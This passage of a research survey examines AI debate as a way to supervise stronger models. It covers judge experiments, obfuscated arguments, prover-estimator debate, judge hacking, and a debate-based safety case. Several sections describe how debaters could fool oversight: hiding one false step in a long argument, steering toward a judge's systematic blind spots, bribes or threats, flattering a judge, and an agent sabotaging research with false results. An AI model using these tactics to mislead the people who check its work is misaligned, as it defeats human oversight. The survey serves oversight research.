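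Some of this improvement only undoes the harm done by the proposer's speeches. When Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, with no speeches, it made false acceptances in 16.0% of cases and false rejections in 21.0%. The proposer's defense cut false rejections to 2.5% but raised false acceptances to 27.7%. Adding the critic lowered false acceptances to 18.5%, still slightly above the 16.0% without speeches. Compared with no speeches, then, the main effect of debate on this judge was to reduce false rejections. The judges in the first two rows, however, made fewer false acceptances with debate than with the answer alone.

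The 14-point gain in the first row also depends on the wording of the judge's instructions, which told it to distrust the proposer's defense and work through an example independently. With simpler instructions, the judge did better in consultancy and about the same in debate, so the gain shrank to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable figure. The stricter instructions seem to have encouraged the judge to invent bugs. In one debate, the proposer and critic both rightly said that a program was correct, but the judge claimed that the program would overwrite the last item in a list. The line just above the one the judge quoted prevents this. However, simpler instructions made the gpt-oss judge worse, partly because it more often returned its verdict in an unreadable format.

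### A better critic and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions are both met: the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the criticism rather than summarize it as testimony.

The first condition compares the critic's macro-F1 with that of a judge who sees only the bare answer. In the first row of the table, the judge scored 0.66 on bare answers and the critic about 0.86, going by its reported error rates. After reading the critic's opening statement, the judge scored 0.85. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was at most trivially better than the judge, so the judge had little to learn from it. The debaters in all five pairs checked answers better than they produced them, so this ability alone does not guarantee success.

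The team tested this condition further by replacing the 35B judge in the first row with a copy of the 122B debater. The gain from debate dropped from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge did much better than the 35B judge in consultancy but scored about the same in debate.

The problem *Construct a tree* illustrates both conditions. A program receives two numbers, n and s, and must build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that no such tree exists. The proposer's program treated s as too small only when it was less than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. (The total is smallest when every other node hangs directly from the root, so that the root's subtree has size n and each of the n − 1 others has size 1.) Without a critic, the judge worked through the problem statement's samples and one trivial case, drew up a table of check marks and approved the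 program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge derived the minimum again, tried n = 3 and s = 3, and correctly rejected the program because it allowed this input even though the smallest possible total is 5.

The gpt-oss judge behaved differently on a problem called *Blocked Points*. The proposer's program printed 4 when the input was zero, but the right output was 1. The critic correctly said that the program failed on this input, though it misstated what the program would print. Instead of tracing the three lines of code, the judge wrote a table in which a special rule made the program print 1 for an input of zero. The program contained no such rule. The judge dismissed the criticism and gave its verdict a confidence of 0.99.

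Elasky and colleagues found the same contrast across many transcripts. The three judges that benefited from debate did their own checking in at least 88% of their correct verdicts, in both consultancy and debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy but only 31% in debate, as though it had left the checking to the critic. The smaller Qwen judge also checked less once a critic had spoken.

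Judges that accepted a wrong answer had generally done too little checking. On the ARC puzzles, at least 89% of false acceptances came from judges that adopted the proposer's rule and tested the answer against that rule instead of against the puzzle. The two weaker judges of code mostly repeated what the debaters had said as if that were checking. False rejections usually came with a detailed but mistaken argument.

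These figures come from a version of Claude Opus that sorted the transcripts by how the judge had reasoned. No person checked its labels, and one of the judges it assessed was also a Claude Opus model. The drop from 82% to 31% is probably too large to be a labeling artifact, but smaller differences are less reliable.

The evidence for the first condition is stronger than for the second. The judges that gained from debate scored within three points of their critics, and a judge that copied the critic without checking would do just as well. Checking matters more when the critic is no better overall but makes different mistakes, because the judge must then work out who is right in each case. It also matters when the critic has a reason to mislead, but the critic had none here because the instructions described a collaborative review in which proposer and critic could both win. None of the five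 pairs combined a clearly superior critic with a judge that rarely checked, which would best test whether the second condition is needed separately.

Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis that fits five pairs, and acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate it from general differences in ability, because the three successful pairs were also the most capable. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an informal account of the work, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal suggest that debate starts to help once the judge passes some threshold of capability. This resembles Irving and Askell's intuition about human judges. Either explanation is a reason to test the critic and judge on a small sample with known answers before relying on debate for a new kind of task, and to read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks anything.

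### Debates without rebuttals

Elasky and colleagues also ran a shorter version of the debate in which the judge saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement. On the three successful pairs, the judge's verdicts matched the full debate's in 94% to 99% of cases, and macro-F1 did not differ measurably. Kenton and colleagues had likewise found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. The shorter version costs about half as much with the Opus models and roughly a quarter as much with the Gemini models.

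Rebuttals did affect the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, but did not improve it. They moved 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way. False acceptances rose from 11.1% to 14.9%, while false rejections fell by about the same amount.

This seems to conflict with the findings of Michael and colleagues, whose human judges sometimes went wrong by stopping after one round. But those judges could not read the story, so each round could bring them new evidence. A model judge that can read the whole program only needs to be told where to look. The result is therefore weak evidence about questions too large for the judge to read, which rounds of narrowing were meant to handle. It also does not show that rebuttals are useless in training, where debaters might learn to use them better.

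The results of experiments like these also depend on whether the answer key is correct. In earlier work on BigCodeBench, a different set of programming tasks, the researchers found that judges accepted 90% of supposedly wrong answers in debate, compared with 30% when they saw the answer alone. Many of those answers turned out to be reasonable. One task asked for a series of dates with both endpoints included, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test required nine. Approving the ten-date answer therefore counted as a false acceptance. An automated review later flagged problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks, and the team used other tasks for its main experiments.

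### Arguing for what the debater believes

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked whether a debater's beliefs affect how persuasive it is. They used 145 questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who badly needs to pass. They asked four models each question five times and took each model's most frequent answer as its belief. They kept only questions on which all four models answered consistently when the wording changed. This is a loose sense of "belief", and they describe the method as relatively weak. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is less capable than the debaters, then judged their debates.

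All four models won more often when they defended the side they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But another model, GPT-5-chat, compared single arguments by the same debater without knowing which side the debater believed, and rated those against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to contain more evidence and more attacks on the opponent. The researchers suggest that arguing against a belief may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people, but they doubt how far the comparison applies to AI systems.

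A simpler explanation is that the judge already agreed with the debaters. It chose the same side in about 78% of repeated consultancies on a question and about 85% of repeated debates, even when the models arguing changed. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. If models tend to share moral views, the side a debater believes will often be the side the judge already favors. A debater arguing for that side could then win with the weaker argument, which would account for both findings. Because the questions had no correct answers, we can't tell from the experiment whether the debaters' beliefs helped the judge reach the truth.

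The debaters also tried to please the judge. When the researchers described the judge as a person who would probably disagree with the debaters, they often chose to defend that person's presumed view instead of their own. The description was false, since the actual judge had instructions to be objective.

In debates where the two sides spoke in turn, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in every matchup but one. An advantage from speaking second is plausible, because the second speaker could answer everything and had the last word. However, the first speaker had also chosen its side, often against its own belief to suit the described judge, and the second speaker took the remaining side. If the real judge preferred that side, an advantage that came from the position would be wrongly attributed to speaking order. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were about equally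 accurate whether debaters spoke in turn or simultaneously, but a preference for the second speaker could easily go unnoticed in an accuracy figure if it helped honest and dishonest debaters equally. Human judges in the detective debates appeared to favor the first speaker, so results from model judges may not predict even the direction of a human bias.

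## Long arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

A wrong answer can win even when the judge rules correctly on every step they examine. Suppose a dishonest debater presents a 100-step argument, only one step of which is false, and the conclusion depends on all 100. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but not which step is false, so they can only challenge one at random. They pick the false step 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, the judge correctly upholds a true step and the dishonest debater wins.

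Checking more steps raises the judge's chance of finding the flaw only slowly. For an even chance, the judge would have to examine 50 of the 100 steps, and debate was meant to make that much checking unnecessary.

The judge could instead decide that one step holding up is not enough reason to trust the whole trace. A judge who gives each of 100 steps a 99% chance of being true, and treats the steps as independent, should give the whole trace only about a 37% chance (0.99^100). To be 99% sure of the conclusion, the judge would have to be about 99.99% sure of each step. A judge this cautious would reject the dishonest trace, but would also reject a trace of 100 true steps.

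### How the problem appeared in debates between people

Barnes and Christiano ran into such arguments in 2020, while testing debate with human debaters and judges. The debaters argued about physics puzzles that have clear answers but confuse most people. The team recruited its first judges online, and they gave poor verdicts, partly because they paid too little attention. The team then accepted only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. These judges could follow an argument but were unlikely to solve the puzzles alone.

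The team had dealt with evasive debaters by narrowing each round to one challenged objection, and it added a rule against each of the other tactics dishonest debaters used. Some used a vague phrase early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The remedy for AI debaters is cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't tailor its answer to it. With human debaters, a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead. Other debaters could return to the same question indefinitely, so debaters had to give up a little of their score to choose the next topic.

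The team scored debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities instead of counting wins, which would have rewarded overconfidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who puts it at 99.99% will look better than an honest opponent 98% of the time. The debaters also had to state conditional probabilities, because an honest debater may know that claims A and B cannot both be true but not which one is false. That debater can give A a probability of 50%, and B a probability of 0% if A is true.

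None of these rules helps an honest debater who cannot find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano's simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number of more than 600 digits that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors, but finding them is computationally intractable. The honest debater says that it has prime factors smaller than itself, and offers the test with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater denies this, picks a number X, and claims that no such factor lies below X and that none lies above it. The honest debater can reply only that at least one of these claims is false, because reliably identifying a false one would amount to factoring the number. Whichever range the debate moves into, the dishonest debater can split it again.

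Barnes and Christiano do not expect this particular argument to succeed, because the honest debater could explain that factors are notoriously hard to find, so a failure to produce one proves little. They worry more about arguments that can't be answered this way, and describe a general method for constructing them. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". The first assertion is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, because F is false. So exactly one of the two is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. The debater then defends each assertion with two more in the same way. Seven rounds of splitting produce 128 assertions, only one of them false, and the debater who wrote them doesn't know which.

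In a debate about physics, the subclaims also have to sound relevant. The dishonest debater looks for one that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. Barnes and Christiano say they could construct such arguments, without any obvious sign of dishonesty, for all the physics questions they were studying. This is evidence that skilled people can use the tactic widely, but Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

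### Why correct arguments can look the same

A judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones are sometimes long too. An expert often reaches a conclusion quickly, using concepts and instincts built up over many similar problems. To persuade a layperson, the expert has to replace each shortcut with steps the layperson can check, so the argument may be much longer than the expert's own reasoning. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for their physics puzzles, one that was less than half complete already had about 30 claims. The largest disagreement over any of its bottom claims was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favor the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

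A dishonest debater can attack a long, correct argument by saying it must contain a mistake somewhere, which is also what an honest debater would say about an obfuscated argument. The two cases look similar to the judge, who sees a long argument, one debater who says a flaw is unlikely, and another who says it is likely. Every step the judge checks in the correct argument is true, and so is nearly every step in the incorrect one.

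The honest debater could break this symmetry by showing that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. That may be possible for a proof whose lemmas are easy to test, but it is harder when the debater's confidence comes from long experience, which the judge cannot share. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can rely on an argument only if it is small enough for random checking to find a flaw, or robust enough to remain correct unless it contains many flaws.

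### Prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 protocol, avoids obfuscated arguments by making the debaters write out the complete argument, which gives up much of the saving that recursion offers. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) keeps the recursion but no longer requires the second debater to find the flaw, only to give reasonable probabilities for where it might be.

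The first debater is the prover and the second is the estimator. They proceed as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim under debate is true.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims that would together settle it.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, conditional on how the earlier subclaims turn out.
4. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
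5. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4.
6. Once a claim is simple enough, the judge decides whether it is true.

In the last round, the prover's reward is the gap between the judge's verdict, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false, and the estimator's probability. The reward is positive if the prover correctly predicted whether the verdict would be higher or lower than that probability, and negative if not. The judge plays no part in earlier rounds. A computer draws an outcome for each subclaim using the estimator's probabilities and works out whether those outcomes would make the larger claim true. The prover bets on whether the result will be higher or lower than the estimator's previous probability for that claim. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and the stakes rise every round. The prover also gets a small reward at the start that depends on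 how much the estimator agrees with its answer.

For simplicity, this example puts all 100 steps of the trace, one of them false, in a single round. The estimator cannot find the false step, so it gives each step a 99% chance of being true. If the prover picks a step and says that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 if the step is true, which happens 99 times in 100, and loses 0.99 if the step is false, so its average gain is zero. The average is also zero if the prover says that 99% is too high. The prover therefore cannot profit from the flaw unless it knows more than the estimator about where the flaw is.

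The estimator can consistently give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being true while knowing that the conclusion is false, because the steps are not independent. It gives the first step 99/100. If that step is true, the false one is among the other 99, so the second gets 98/99, and so on until the last step, which gets zero if all the others are true. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the conclusion a probability of zero. If the steps were independent, the conclusion would have a 37% chance.

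### What the theorem guarantees

The soundness part of the theorem concerns a prover that may lie. For any strategy the prover uses, some estimator, needing only moderately more computation, limits the prover's average reward to roughly a fixed amount times the share of questions it answers correctly. The completeness part concerns an honest prover that can answer all its own subclaims and splits each claim in a stable way. This prover can earn at least the fixed amount on nearly every question, whatever the estimator does. To maximize its reward, a prover should therefore answer almost all questions correctly, provided that the estimator responds to its strategy about as well as possible. The guarantee is about average rewards, so the wrong side may still win a particular debate.

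Stability limits how much small errors in the estimates can add up. In their appendix, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split of a claim into subclaims ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the subclaims' probabilities cause an error of at most ρε in the larger claim's probability. A chain of ten steps that must all be true has ρ = 10, because a 1% chance of error at each step can add up to a 10% chance that the chain fails. A claim that rests on a majority of nine pieces of evidence has ρ = 1.8, because at least five pieces must be wrong together to overturn it. If each piece has a 1% chance of being wrong, five or more can be wrong together at most 1.8% of the time.

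The fixed amount in the theorem is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debaters split a claim. For scale, the largest possible reward in a single round is about 1. Two splits into chains of ten produce 100 bottom steps and guarantee the honest prover only 1/1,000, while two splits into majorities of nine guarantee about 1/6. Noticing a difference of 1/1,000 would take roughly a thousand debates, but challenging a step at random finds the one false step about once in a hundred tries. By this rough estimate, prover-estimator debate has no advantage over random challenges when the argument is a plain chain of steps.

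An unstable argument can deprive an honest prover of the reward. Suppose all 100 steps are true, but the estimator rates the conclusion as false and uses the same conditional probabilities as before. It still gives each individual step a 99% chance of being true. The estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion but only one percentage point off on any step, so the prover can win very little by challenging one, and the true conclusion is falsely rejected.

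The soundness proof does not use stability, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by splitting a claim into an unstable or obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. Developers could also tell when the protocol had failed to be useful, because the prover's average reward would stay below a known threshold.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to make an unstable argument stable by replacing each bottom claim with a majority vote over several pieces of evidence. This works only if the pieces are sufficiently independent. If most of them repeat the same mistake, the vote will be wrong, and the protocol has no way to check for this. So when developers use voting to obtain stability, safety does depend on someone knowing that the evidence is independent. The theorem also assumes that the judge's answers on the bottom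 claims are correct, so it doesn't cover systematic errors in those answers.

### Which real arguments are stable

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) acknowledge in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that they have not settled whether most questions have stable arguments. In the discussion below that post, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She said the protocol does not solve the examples from 2020. A judge could always have avoided false acceptances by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was accepting the correct arguments that look the same, and those are often unstable.

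Barnes was discussing the original, stricter definition of stability, which required errors to shrink at every level. That definition ruled out any proof that needs all its steps to be correct. Letting errors grow by a factor of ρ allows such proofs in principle, but much of the difficulty returns because the rewards fall. Irving agreed with her overall assessment and said he hoped for more experiments with people and for sets of questions designed to reveal obfuscation. Li and colleagues likewise credit the protocol with avoiding obfuscated arguments only for problems with sufficiently stable decompositions.

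Barnes also conceded that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. For example, the six-step trace of the rental program in the first section depends on every step, so the false fifth step ruins it. The prover could instead run the program on many different customer histories, without resting its case on any single test. But if the same person wrote all the tests and never thought of cancellations, the tests would all miss the bug. A judge who can't read the whole program may also be unable to tell whether the tests are independent.

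### What the estimator must know and compute

The estimator in the proof keeps a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations and 100 have about 10^30, and the bound on the estimator's size grows at least as fast as the square of the number of combinations. The debaters therefore have to split claims into small groups and cannot handle 100 steps at once, as they do in the simplified example.

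A bigger problem is that Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a good, reasonably small estimator exists but give no practical way to obtain one. They construct it by starting with uniform guesses and repeatedly correcting any errors the prover could exploit. They note that nobody can run this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers, which would take exponential computation to find. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds an estimator about as good.

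The estimator must also know roughly what the prover knows. One commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving replied that in the proof both debaters have the same methods for answering questions, as when they are copies of one model or very similar models. He said a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator had no defense against.

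### The first attempt with trained models

Guan and Hou (2026) describe the experiment in *When Debate Fails* as the first to train language models in prover-estimator debate. They used multiple-choice questions about long passages and Meta's Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, very small by current standards. Stronger language models stood in for the judge. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between the probability it gave and the correct value of 1 or 0. They updated the prover less often, using reinforcement learning.

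Neither model learned its role. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without steady improvement. The prover's average reward remained negative or close to zero, and in the smallest model its behavior barely changed. In a sample debate between the 3-billion-parameter models, the prover's subclaims drifted from the original question, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage.

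Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what reinforcement learning can achieve, not merely to scale. Their evidence for this is thin. The 8-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training, and all three models were too weak to split claims sensibly. The stand-in judges gave noisy verdicts, which added noise to the reward. The estimator also learned from labels on individual subclaims, whereas in the protocol it simply loses whatever the prover gains.

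Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow to save computation and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. The models failed to learn even without such arguments, which shows that training is an obstacle. The experiment did not test whether an estimator can withstand obfuscation. Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator separately until its probabilities are accurate, and testing it against hidden flaws only once joint training is stable.

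## How debaters can exploit a judge's systematic errors

A debater can win by finding a step that the judge gets wrong and making the verdict depend on it, whereas an obfuscated argument can win even if the judge makes no mistake. In a recursive debate, the judge rules on only one step, and the debaters choose which one, so a judge who is right about almost every step may still give many wrong verdicts.

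### How few judgements a debate needs

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how few bits (zeros and ones) of the question and transcript the judge must read to reach the right verdict. Their judge is a simple program, and their debaters have unlimited computing power.

Their most efficient protocol treats a computation as a network of logic gates, each of which turns two bits into one. The first debater writes down the output of every gate. The second debater looks for a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs and writes down its address. The judge reads the address, the gate's claimed output and its two inputs, then checks those three bits against the rule for that type of gate. If the output is wrong, the second debater wins.

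It takes log₂(s) bits to give an address among s gates, so the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. For a million gates that is 23 bits, 20 of which only give the address. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length is enough for every problem that an efficient debate can settle. They put the number at around 20 for an input of a million bits, but 20 is strictly the minimum when the answer depends on every bit of the input, and harder problems may need a multiple of it. Letting the judge look in random places and be wrong up to a third of the time would lower the minimum by only three bits.

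This is encouraging for anyone who has to pay human judges. But it also means a single check settles the whole debate, and the proof assumes the judge performs it correctly. That assumption is reasonable for a logic gate, whose four possible pairs of inputs fit in a table, but a person deciding whether a refund routine runs only after a deposit has no such table. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how their count would change if the protocol had to consult human judgement.

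### A judge who is right 99% of the time

Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of steps, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate toward any of 300 steps. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that the judge is right about all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So there is a 95% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them, and a debater who knows which one can steer the debate there. For that chance to be only 5%, the judge would have to be wrong about no more than one step in 5,800.

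A debater in either role can steer the debate toward the judge's errors. If the honest debater offers a trace of 300 true steps, the dishonest one needs to find only one that the judge will wrongly reject. If the dishonest debater writes the trace, it must include a false step, but it can try many places and wordings until it finds a falsehood that the judge will accept. The honest debater may then identify the false step and still lose.

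The honest debater's choice of which step to challenge provides some protection against the judge's errors. If a trace contains three false steps and the judge would accept only two of them, the honest debater can challenge the third. The dishonest debater therefore does best with a trace whose only false step is one the judge will accept.

In practice, the judge's errors probably aren't independent, because a judge who misreads one step is likely to misread similar ones. Suppose the 300 steps come in ten groups of 30, and the judge gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong. The chance that the judge is wrong about at least one step falls to about 10%. But when the judge gets a group wrong, a debater has 30 steps to exploit and can guess the rest after discovering one.

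These calculations assume that the judge's errors are systematic, meaning that the judge is wrong about the same steps every time. Another judge with the same accuracy might instead make random errors, with a 1% chance of one on any step. The table shows how often each judge would give a wrong ruling if the debater knew the judge's habits completely.

| | Random slips on 1% of readings | Always wrong about 1% of steps |
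|---|---|---|
| Step picked at random, one reading | 1% | 1% |
| Step picked at random, majority of three readings | 0.03% | 1% |
| Debater picks from 300 steps, one reading | 1% | 95% |
| Debater picks from 300 steps, majority of three readings | 0.03% | 95% |

A debater can't exploit random slips, because every step is equally likely to produce one. An ordinary accuracy test asks each question once and picks the questions without regard to the judge's weaknesses, so a judge that errs at random 1% of the time and one that always errs on the same 1% of questions would both score 99%. To tell them apart, experimenters would have to repeat the questions and check whether each judge got the same ones wrong every time.

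### Judge hacking

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warned that a debater might find and exploit a "bug" in the human judge, much as it might exploit one in the software that runs the debate. The paper compares real judges with an ideal judge who starts from accurate probabilities and updates them correctly on each piece of evidence. It leaves open how badly debate fails as a judge departs from that ideal. It also mentions bribes and threats, which can work even if the debater can't carry them out, as long as the judge believes it can.

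In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk at Cambridge, Voudouris (2026) treated supervising AI as a hard version of the principal-agent problem, in which a person delegates work to an agent with different incentives. Here the agent is also more capable than its supervisor, who can check only a fraction of its work. Voudouris argued that debaters can exploit a judge's systematic errors by steering arguments toward the judge's blind spots. As a partial remedy, he proposed juries whose members tend to make different mistakes.

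Voudouris, Witte and Akata develop the analysis in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they consider it crucial that debate be robust in the worst case over "adversarially reachable claims", the claims a debater could steer the argument to. On this view, a judge's average accuracy matters less than whether a debater can reach any claim the judge would get wrong.

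Most experiments with judges measure something closer to average accuracy than to the worst case. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* acknowledges that its results provide little evidence about the worst case, because its debaters defended statements that the researchers had assigned. The 84% judge accuracy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* has the same limitation. Those debaters could choose their arguments, but nobody had trained them over thousands of debates to find out what those particular judges get wrong.

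A debater could find a judge's systematic errors without understanding human psychology. If it chose steps at random, it would hit one of the judge's errors about once in a hundred debates, or about 200 times in 20,000 training debates. Each win would reinforce the argument that produced it. If the error was systematic, the argument would keep winning, whereas after a random error it would usually fail the next time and the reinforcement would fade. Training has already produced cruder attempts to sway a judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a model arguing without an opponent remarked, "The judge is convinced".

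### Letting the challenger overrule the judge

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a way to make debate tolerate some systematic errors without knowing where they are. Theorists usually think of debate as a shortcut to the result of a much longer computation, which would examine every branch of the argument and consult the judge at the end of each. They assume that this computation would give a safe answer if it were run. Irving thinks this is a strong assumption, because the computation would have to avoid every question on which people are systematically wrong.

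He therefore starts from a computation that is safe only if the judge makes no errors, or perhaps only random ones. He then assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, in unknown places. More precisely, μ is a probability distribution over questions, and the judge's answer to a question drawn from μ is wrong with probability at most ε. The debate then has an extra rule:

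1. Alice defends a statement, and Bob tries to refute it.
2. Bob chooses a classifier R, which marks some questions as rejected. For each question x, R(x) is 1 if he rejects the judge's answer and 0 if he accepts it.
3. The rejected questions may make up at most a fraction ε of μ, so Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε when x is drawn from μ.
4. Alice and Bob debate as usual. If they reach a rejected question, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

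If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives every change Bob is allowed to make. This protects against accepting false statements. If Alice's statement is false and the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, Bob can reject exactly those questions and fill in the correct answers. The debate then proceeds as if the judge made no errors, and Alice loses.

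The drawback is more false rejections, because Bob may overturn correct answers too. Suppose the rental company has repaired its program, so the refund routine runs only after a deposit. Alice's six-step trace is now sound, but it depends on the judge's answer to that one question. Bob can reject the question, change the answer and defeat a true claim.

Alice needs an argument that holds even when many of the answers supporting it are wrong. Suppose ε is 1% and μ covers a million equally likely questions. Bob can then overturn 10,000 answers. Even if Alice had 10,000 traces with no question in common, Bob could break them all by changing one answer in each. But a claim that rested on a majority of 100,000 questions would survive. If the judge were wrong on 10,000 of those questions and Bob overturned another 10,000, the remaining 80,000 would still support Alice. Few claims about a refund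 routine rest on that many questions.

The guarantee also depends on Bob knowing where the judge errs. If Bob has limited computing power, he may miss some of the judge's errors, and Alice could still exploit those. Irving thinks something useful can probably be proved for limited debaters too, but he is not confident about this.

### Which questions count toward the error rate

The meaning of ε depends on the distribution μ, and Irving describes two candidates for μ. One is a natural distribution, such as the questions people ordinarily answer. The other is the distribution of questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. These could be very different, because debaters might concentrate on strange questions that almost never come up otherwise. People could be wrong about nearly all of those questions and still be right about 99% of ordinary ones, so a low error rate on ordinary questions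 is not enough for safety.

Bob's power to overturn answers does not fully solve this. If the strange questions make up less than a fraction ε of the natural distribution, Bob can overturn the answers to all of them. He could then correct every error among those answers, but also block every true claim that depends on them. Developers can observe the second distribution by running the trained debaters, but they would still have to assume that judges are mostly right on it, and it would shift as the debaters learned.

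Bob also cannot practically write down his classifier, which needs an entry for every possible question. Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob instead, as in cross-examination. The protocol saves this copy, called Cliff, after the debaters see the main question but before they begin to argue. It then puts each later question to Cliff in his saved state to find out if Bob rejects the judge's answer. A check on randomly drawn questions makes sure Cliff does not reject too many of the judge's answers. This check needs no human judgements because it only counts Cliff's rejections.

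Cliff must decide in advance how to respond to any question the debate might reach, so he has to anticipate the judge's blind spots across the whole argument, even though the debate will follow only one branch. Working out the rejections as the debate narrows would be easier, but the judge may face the same question in different branches, and Irving does not know how to divide Bob's allowance among them.

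### Choosing ε without an answer key

In a comment on the post, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose a value for ε. Irving had said that assumptions about human judges should be verifiable by experiment. But an experiment can measure a judge's error rate only on questions with known answers, and many of the questions that debate is meant to handle have no source of correct answers.

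Irving replied that developers could roughly estimate ε using questions on which more resources, such as more time for a team of experts, would produce more accurate answers. They could compare these answers with the judge's, but they would need to know μ, which he admits is hard. Alternatively, they could choose ε by raising it until the protocol stopped making progress on the work they need done, such as AI safety research, and then lowering it slightly. Irving concedes that this option "isn't amazing".

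Neither option removes the objection. A team of experts will catch the mistakes of a hurried judge, but not the mistakes the experts share. The second option finds the largest ε at which the protocol is still useful, but it does not measure how often the judge is wrong. If the protocol stops being useful when ε exceeds 0.5% and the judge is wrong on 1% of questions, the guarantee does not hold, and the developers would not learn this from the procedure.

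Wei Dai also doubted that many true claims would survive Bob's changes. He imagined replacing the human judge with an oracle that always knows whether a given program will eventually stop. Alice wants to show that a particular program stops, but cannot prove it without the oracle. The oracle's answers relevant to this program are a tiny fraction of its answers about all programs, so Bob can overturn all of the relevant ones. Wei Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy is, and Irving's reply addressed only the choice of ε. The analogy is probably too pessimistic for claims with many kinds of support, but it fits narrow technical questions well, including the one about the refund routine.

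Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought the proposal needed a much richer account of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed, stressed or being manipulated, and the difficulty of a question depends on who is answering it. Some of these influences cause random errors, while manipulation can push errors in a chosen direction. Irving's assumption limits how many errors there are, but a persuasive debater may be able to create new ones. For example, a judge who answers a question correctly in a calm test may get it wrong after reading five pages of a debater's argument.

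### Where judge error enters a safety case

Developers who wanted to rely on debate would have to show that judge error does not undermine it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines the argument they would need. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. This one concerns a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research for an AI company in a data center with no outside connection. The main danger the paper examines is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results.

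The argument rests on four claims. First, training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible. Second, an agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases. Third, continued training while the agent is in use keeps that share small. Fourth, the agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few wrong answers.

Judge error enters at the second claim. Even if debate perfectly reproduces what a judge would conclude after examining every branch, the conclusion will be wrong if the judge is wrong about the decisive points. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they ask only for a limit on systematic ones. Because a model that imitates human judges decides the training debates, this limit must cover both the humans' errors and the model's errors in imitating them.

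The evidence on the human judgements could come from trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can check the answers. Buhl and colleagues note that such results may not carry over to fields without checkable answers. In those fields, researchers could test whether judges fall for known biases, but would miss any bias they had not thought of. It is also unclear how low the error rate has to be. The 300-step calculation suggests that even 1% would be far too high if debaters can find the errors.

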